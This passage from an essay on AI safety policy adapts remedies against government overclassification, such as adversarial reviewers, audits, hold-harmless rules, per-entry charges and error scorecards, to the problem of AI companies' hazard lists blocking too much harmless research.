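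When the decision is recorded as the panel's, the blame moves to the panel. Members who feared blame as much as the reviewer does would use the same 0.05% threshold and reject all 180 objections, because each of those topics has a 0.5% chance of misuse. A good argument can correct the panel's estimate of the odds or show what research an entry blocks, but it cannot change what happens to panel members after a miss. The American panel may be a poor guide, since releasing a decades-old document seldom carries much risk. Shared responsibility should make a company's panel somewhat bolder than a lone reviewer, but the company also has to hold the panel responsible for keeping unnecessary entries.

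Even an opponent with nothing to fear may come to share the reviewers' outlook. Lin suggests that many officials agree overclassification is widespread but believe it seldom happens in their own office, because the topics there really are important. Someone who spends years reading about possible attacks could easily come to think the same about biology. A fixed term of a year or two would help, as long as the panel, not the reviewers, chose the successor. An opponent who hoped for reappointment would have a reason to please whoever decided it.

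Short terms have a drawback, because opponents may need time to learn which arguments work. Between 2015 and 2019 the American panel ruled on documents sought by three frequent appellants. It released at least part of 227 of 244 documents for the first, 70 of 73 for the second, and 66 of 95 for the third. Practice may not explain these results, since all three chose their own subjects. Still, a company could overlap the terms so that each opponent trains the next.

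No one knows virology, toxicology and protein design well enough to contest entries in all of them. A reviewer without the relevant training would miss harmless uses and might defend dangerous ones by mistake. The company could rotate working scientists through the role and give each one the entries closest to their own research, which would also limit what any one of them could leak. But a scientist may want an entry removed because it blocks their own project, so the panel should know what they work on and ask someone from a neighbouring field to check their argument.

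The role could also become a ritual in which the opponent files the same objection to every entry, the owner pastes in the same reply, and the panel approves the entry. Nemeth's experiments suggest that people easily discount a critic who is only playing a part. After the Church abolished the devil's advocate, it invited Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her sainthood. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, but he clearly meant it. A company could likewise choose a scientist who has already complained about its safeguards and let them decide which entries to contest.

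Having the opponent do more work on each objection may also help. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment company that, after choosing a stock, has someone spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about it. She thinks this comes close to real dissent, though she offers the company as an example, not as a test of the method. An opponent who wrote ten such memos a year might achieve more than one who filed 200 short objections.

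The panel also has limited time. The American panel decided 49 appeals in the 2010 financial year, 24 in 2019 and 18 in 2023. At 18 a year, a company's panel would need about eleven years to rule on objections to all 200 entries in the example, so the opponent should start with the entries that block the most research.

Owners can also stall. LLRX found about 400 appeals waiting for an agency to send the records, some of them since 2011. A company should set a deadline for the owner's written answer and let the panel decide without the answer if the deadline passes. The panel could then rely on the opponent's case for ordinary entries. But an owner's silence doesn't make a topic safer, so the panel should get its own expert advice before removing any entry where missing a real hazard could be catastrophic.

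## Audits, protection for reasonable decisions and a price on each entry

An opponent can get a bad entry removed, but the reviewer who wrote it will be just as cautious about the next topic. Several proposals try to change reviewers' incentives. Most come from people who want the US government to keep fewer secrets, so the proposals need adapting for a list where missing a single hazard could be catastrophic.

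### Written reasons

Since 1995 American officials who create a new secret have had to give a concise reason. They can do so with a code such as "1.4(b)", which stands for information from foreign governments. Goitein and Shapiro propose a short electronic form on which officials would describe the damage that release could do. An official who couldn't think of any damage would probably give up on classifying the document rather than invent some. In an emergency, officials could skip the full form, but the document would lose its protection after ten days.

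The company could require reviewers to state on the hazard list form how someone might misuse the topic, how likely that misuse is, what the model's answer would add to information available elsewhere, and which harmless work the entry would block. If the company's threshold for the probability of misuse is 1%, a reviewer who writes "0.5%" has shown that the topic doesn't belong on the list.

A nervous reviewer might exaggerate the probability and write "2%" instead. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes intelligence analysts protecting themselves in a similar way, by exaggerating a threat because underestimating it would be worse. To discourage this, the company could ask someone who doesn't decide what goes on the list to estimate the probability separately.

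Reviewers might also paste the same reason into every form. Goitein and Shapiro expect some of this, but think even stock answers take more thought than clicking through a menu. The ten-day limit is a bigger problem, because a reviewer could release a dangerous topic by forgetting a form. After ten days, the system could alert the reviewer's manager instead.

### Random audits

Goitein and Shapiro propose that each agency's inspector general check a random sample of 20–30 documents from an official's work. The auditors would return six months later if more than 25% of the decisions were unsound, a limit meant to leave room for honest disagreement. They would also return if the official had ignored procedures or used secrecy to hide misconduct. Officials who kept failing would face remedial training, then a negative report in their personnel file, then temporary and finally permanent loss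 of the power to classify. Their managers could lose bonuses.

At an AI company, auditors from outside the team that owns the list could sample 25 of a reviewer's entries. They would read the reason for each entry and check some of the requests it blocked, because a classifier can misapply a sound rule. A reviewer who repeatedly failed these audits would first get training in the relevant science, then a note in their performance review. After that they would need a colleague's approval for new entries, and eventually lose the right to add any.

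A sample of 25 is enough to separate careful reviewers from careless ones. If 15% of a reviewer's entries are unsound, the sample has a 7% chance of exceeding the limit, compared with 93% if 40% are unsound. Penalties start only after a second failure, which has a probability of about 0.5% for the first reviewer and 86% for the second.

In the 1,000-topic example, 180 of the 200 entries are unsound, so the reviewer would almost certainly fail the audit. To stay within the limit, they could keep only six unsound entries alongside the 20 justified ones, but splitting each justified entry into ten narrower ones would make room for 66. Tetlock and Mellers warn of a similar trick, where managers add easy predictions to improve their accuracy scores. Auditors should therefore also measure how much harmless research the unsound entries block.

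Goitein and Shapiro's audits check only for too much secrecy. If a company's audits did the same, its reviewers could learn to leave doubtful topics off the list. The company's auditors should therefore also sample topics that reviewers considered but did not restrict.

The choice of auditor matters too. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said accountability helps when people know before they decide that they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) explains why. People tend to move towards their audience's views when they know them, and look for weaknesses in their own thinking when they don't. Once people have committed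 to a position, they put their effort into justifying it.

*Do the Right Thing* reports that, in a simulated meeting with advertising agency staff, accountability sometimes led managers to favour information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. To keep reviewers from tailoring their reasons to the auditor, a company could choose each auditor by lot from experts who disagree about how broad the list should be, and name the auditor only after the reasons are written. Someone other than the original reviewer should reassess old entries.

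### Protection for reasonable misses

Audits give reviewers more reason to avoid overblocking. But if they still fear punishment for every miss, they may feel that no decision is safe. Goitein and Shapiro therefore add a "hold harmless" rule. It would protect officials who made a reasonable, good-faith decision not to classify something. It would also protect those who failed to repeat an existing secrecy marking because nobody had given them clear instructions. It would not protect officials who acted negligently or wilfully.

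A company could apply the rule by naming a few topics that reviewers must always restrict. For other topics, it would not punish a reviewer for missing a hazard if they had recorded a reasonable case for leaving the topic off the list. Reviewers would still have a reason to be careful, since a careless reviewer would have no such record.

The rule works only if reviewers believe the promise. To restore the 1% threshold in the example, the blame a reviewer expects for a miss must fall from 990 units to 49.5, so the reviewer must be 95% sure that the promise will protect them completely. If the reviewer is only 50% sure, the threshold rises from 0.05% to just 0.1%, and all 180 unnecessary entries stay. But if audits had already raised the weight the reviewer gives to overblocking from 0.5 to 5, being 50% sure would be enough to restore the 1% threshold.

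Reviewers would have good reason to doubt the promise. Tetlock and Mellers explain in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011) that people who know an event happened exaggerate how predictable it was, and judge decisions more by their results than by the care behind them. After an epidemic, a reasonable decision could easily look negligent, and the rule doesn't cover negligence. Legal protection can also come too late, as it did for the head of children's services in Haringey.

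The public would probably not respect the rule after a disaster, and a company's promise does not bind courts, legislators or journalists. The company can still protect a reviewer's pay and job, and keep their name private unless the law requires disclosure. It could also make its own inquiry fairer by giving outside experts the reviewer's record along with records for similar topics that nobody had misused, without telling them which one led to the disaster.

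The promise to protect reasonable decisions is easier to keep for smaller misses, which attract less attention. For topics that could cause a catastrophe, reviewers will probably stay cautious whatever the company promises. That is tolerable because a low threshold is easiest to justify for those topics.

### Lin's charge for secrecy

Lin argues that officials classify too much partly because secrecy costs them nothing. His 2014 proposal charges for each document according to how many words it keeps secret and at what level:

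C = Σ CᵢWᵢ

Here Wᵢ is the number of words at secrecy level i, and Cᵢ is the price per word at that level. Unclassified words are free. Lin's example has 4,000 unclassified words, 450 secret words at a price of 5, and 200 top secret words at a price of 50:

(0 × 4,000) + (5 × 450) + (50 × 200) = 12,250.

To convert the score into money, Lin divides the $11.6 billion the US government spent on classification in 2013 by about 80 million decisions. This gives roughly $145 per decision, or $3.60 a word if each decision covers a 40-word paragraph. He prices a top secret word at ten times as much, $36, so the document in the example would cost $8,820.

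Each office would have a budget for secrecy and could keep some or all of what it didn't spend. An office that overspent would have to move money from other work or ask for more.

Lin also suggests that offices could make room for new secrets by releasing old ones. At an exchange rate of ten to one, a new document with a score of 10,000 would require the release of old documents with scores totaling 100,000. An old secret would earn less credit the closer it was to its release date, so offices would gain little by releasing it just before then.

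Charging per word would not suit a list of blocked topics, because the single word "toxin" might block more research than a page about a rare virus. The company could instead charge for each harmless request that an entry blocks, and charge less for each one it sends to a weaker model. If an entry sent 450 harmless requests to the weaker model at a price of 1 each and blocked another 200 at 10 each, it would cost 2,450. The price should not rise with the danger of the topic, the way Lin's rises with the level of secrecy, because that would discourage the most important entries.

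The company can estimate these numbers by checking a sample of blocked requests, without waiting for complaints. In the 1,000-topic example, a charge of 9.5 for every entry would raise the reviewer's threshold from 0.05% to about 1%. A charge on confirmed mistakes alone would have to be 190 to have the same effect. The 20 dangerous topics would stay on the list because the expected blame for leaving one off is 49.5.

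### When a budget forces out a needed entry

If each entry has a price, a reviewer can always pay to add another, whereas a reviewer with a fixed budget can run out. Suppose the budget covers exactly the 20 entries that belong on the list, and a new technique then gives ten more topics a 5% chance of misuse. Listing each one would save the company a net 40, but the reviewer can't add any without removing others, so the company loses 400 in total.

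If the loss from a miss is 99,000 instead of 990, all 1,000 topics belong on the list. Limiting the list to 20 entries then causes a loss of about 95,000, roughly a hundred times the 900 lost to the original overblocking.

Trading old entries for new ones has a similar limit. If each new entry required removing ten old ones, the reviewer with 180 unnecessary entries could add 18 new topics. Adding a nineteenth would mean removing ten entries that belonged on the list. Lin's high ratio therefore suits a government with many old secrets better than a company with a short list. Reviewers might also remove entries that nobody asks about, so the credit for a removal should depend on how many harmless requests it unblocks.

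The company could exempt topics that might cause a catastrophe from the price, but reviewers would then have a reason to put doubtful topics in that category, so auditors would have to check their choices. The company should not let reviewers keep unspent money, because that would pay them to leave hazards off the list. Spending it on a more accurate classifier would be safer.

Lin intends his charge to supplement audits, because a formula cannot determine which secrets are legitimate. He also recommends starting in a few offices, perhaps by recording scores without charging anyone. A company could publish each entry's cost internally for a few months and check whether reviewers narrowed the most expensive ones.

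### Judging the process or the result

Written reasons, audits and the hold-harmless rule make reviewers accountable mostly for how they reach a decision, while a charge for blocked requests makes them accountable for the result. Researchers have studied this choice for decades. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed studies of how accountability affects judgement, which it can improve, worsen or leave unchanged.

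Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for each approach. Judging people only by results punishes them for bad luck and may lead them to copy their colleagues, since an employer can't dismiss everyone. Employees may also manipulate the figures. When the food company Heinz paid managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, they changed the timing of shipments and prepaid for services, which cost the company money.

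When employees are judged only on process, rules can turn into rituals, and employees may put more effort into looking careful than into being right. Judging results leaves them free to find better methods. Many experiments emphasize the benefits of judging the process, but in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock point out gaps in that research.

Some organizations combine the two. Banks have let traders earn large rewards for profits as long as they stay within risk limits. A bank can still dismiss a trader who makes money by breaking those limits.

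Misuse is too rare to be a fair measure of a reviewer's results, but overblocking is common enough to count. If a company judged reviewers by numbers for overblocking and by written reasons for misses, the numbers might get more attention because they are easier to compare. As a substitute for counting actual misuse, the company can count how many dangerous requests get through in safety tests.

### A scorecard for both errors

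Critics blamed US intelligence agencies for failing to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for the opposite error of concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". An agency that responds only by changing how readily it gives warnings will make fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. It needs better information or better judgement to reduce both.

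The same thing happened with sharing secrets. After 2001, critics wanted agencies to share more, and many agencies did so through a common network. In 2010 a soldier in Iraq copied thousands of confidential documents from that network and released them. The CIA had been criticized for staying off the network, but after the leak its decision looked wise.

Tetlock and Mellers suggest scoring forecasts for accuracy and letting policymakers decide how much weight each error gets. On a hazard list, the company could state how many wrongly blocked requests are as bad as one miss, and calculate a total:

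total = (misses × exchange rate) + harmless requests blocked.

In a hypothetical test, 50 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. The table compares four versions of a filter at two exchange rates, which correspond to weights of 990 and 99,000 for a miss in the earlier example.

| Version of the filter | Misses | Harmless requests blocked | Total at 99 to 1 | Total at 9,900 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
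| Current | 5 | 1,000 | 1,495 | 50,500 |
| Stricter, after a scandal | 2 | 2,500 | 2,698 | 22,300 |
| Looser, after complaints | 15 | 300 | 1,785 | 148,800 |
| More accurate | 4 | 400 | 796 | 40,000 |

At 99 to 1, reacting to either the scandal or the complaints makes the total worse. At 9,900 to 1, the stricter filter is the best of the four, even though it blocks a quarter of all harmless requests. The more accurate filter beats the current one at any ratio because it makes fewer of both errors, and the company could also set it more strictly. The difference between four and five misses could be due to chance, so a real test would need a much larger number of dangerous requests.

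Senior managers should set the exchange rate between blocked questions and dangerous answers before they see the results, but they may not want to. Tetlock and Mellers observe that few politicians would admit to accepting any risk of missing a radiological attack on an American city, although accepting no risk would logically mean accepting unlimited false alarms. An AI executive would be just as reluctant to sign a statement that 99 blocked questions are as bad as one dangerous answer. Two rates might be easier to defend, with a much higher one for possible catastrophes.

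The company could publish the totals, the exchange rates and both error counts without revealing any entries. Readers who disagreed with a rate could then apply their own. Outsiders should choose the test requests, because the company could improve its score by adding easy ones.

### Drug deadlines and the danger of overcorrection

A company that penalizes overblocking too heavily can miss too many hazards. Suppose it keeps the charge of 190 for each confirmed mistake after better reporting has raised the share of mistakes confirmed from 5% to 50%. The reviewer's threshold then rises to about 8.8%, and the 20 most dangerous topics come off the list. The net loss is 800, nearly as large as the earlier loss from overblocking.

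Drug regulation may offer a real example. In the 1990s the US government gave the FDA target dates for reviewing new drugs, in response to complaints about delays. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* describes a promise to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

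In *Drug-review deadlines and safety problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined how review deadlines affected drug safety. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they used approval times for every drug with a new active ingredient that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that the agency approved many drugs just before the deadline.

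Relias Media's *News Briefs* reported that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were four to five times as likely to be withdrawn later or to need serious safety warnings as drugs approved at other times. The painkiller Vioxx was one of the drugs approved just before a deadline. The four-to-five-fold figure comes from the study as first published, before Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data, so the exact multiple is unreliable. The FDA also disputed the conclusion, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal.

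In the original results, drugs approved after the deadline had fewer problems than drugs approved just before it. If drugs with unclear risks were approved close to the deadline only because they took longer to review, those approved after it should have had at least as many problems. The extra time may have let reviewers find more of the risks. The comparison leaves out patients who benefited from getting a good drug earlier, so it cannot show whether the deadlines did more harm than good.

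Psychiatric Times quotes Carpenter and colleagues' advice to rely "more on staffing and less on deadlines". An AI company that sets deadlines for answering objections to its list should follow this advice. It could also check whether removals cluster in the last few days before a deadline and audit those removals more heavily.

### When nobody can complain

Filtered training data is the hardest case. The table compares how the different remedies would work there.

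| Remedy | Does it need complaints? | Could it work on filtered training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for reports | Yes | Hardly, because users get no notice of a gap |
| Adversarial reviewer | No | Yes, if they can see the terms and the removed text |
| Written reasons | No | Yes, for each term or group of terms |
| Random audits | No | Yes, with a sample of removed documents |
| Hold-harmless rule | No | Partly, but it cannot reveal an unnecessary term |
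| Charge for each entry | No | Yes, based on the harmless text removed |
| Two-error scorecard | No | Yes, if testers can compare filtered and unfiltered models |

Lin's price per word suits training data better than blocked requests, because the company can count the text a filter removes. An auditor could estimate how many harmless words each term removes and charge the list's owner for them. A common term such as "bioinformatics", which was on O'Brien and colleagues' list, would then cost far more than the name of a rare virus. When a document contains several listed terms, the auditor would have to split the charge among them. The count still wouldn't measure how useful the lost text was, since one methods paper may be more useful than a hundred repetitive abstracts.

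The audit has to come before training starts because deleting a term helps only the next model. A late audit could hold up the whole model, so the auditors would face the same kind of deadline pressure as the FDA's reviewers.
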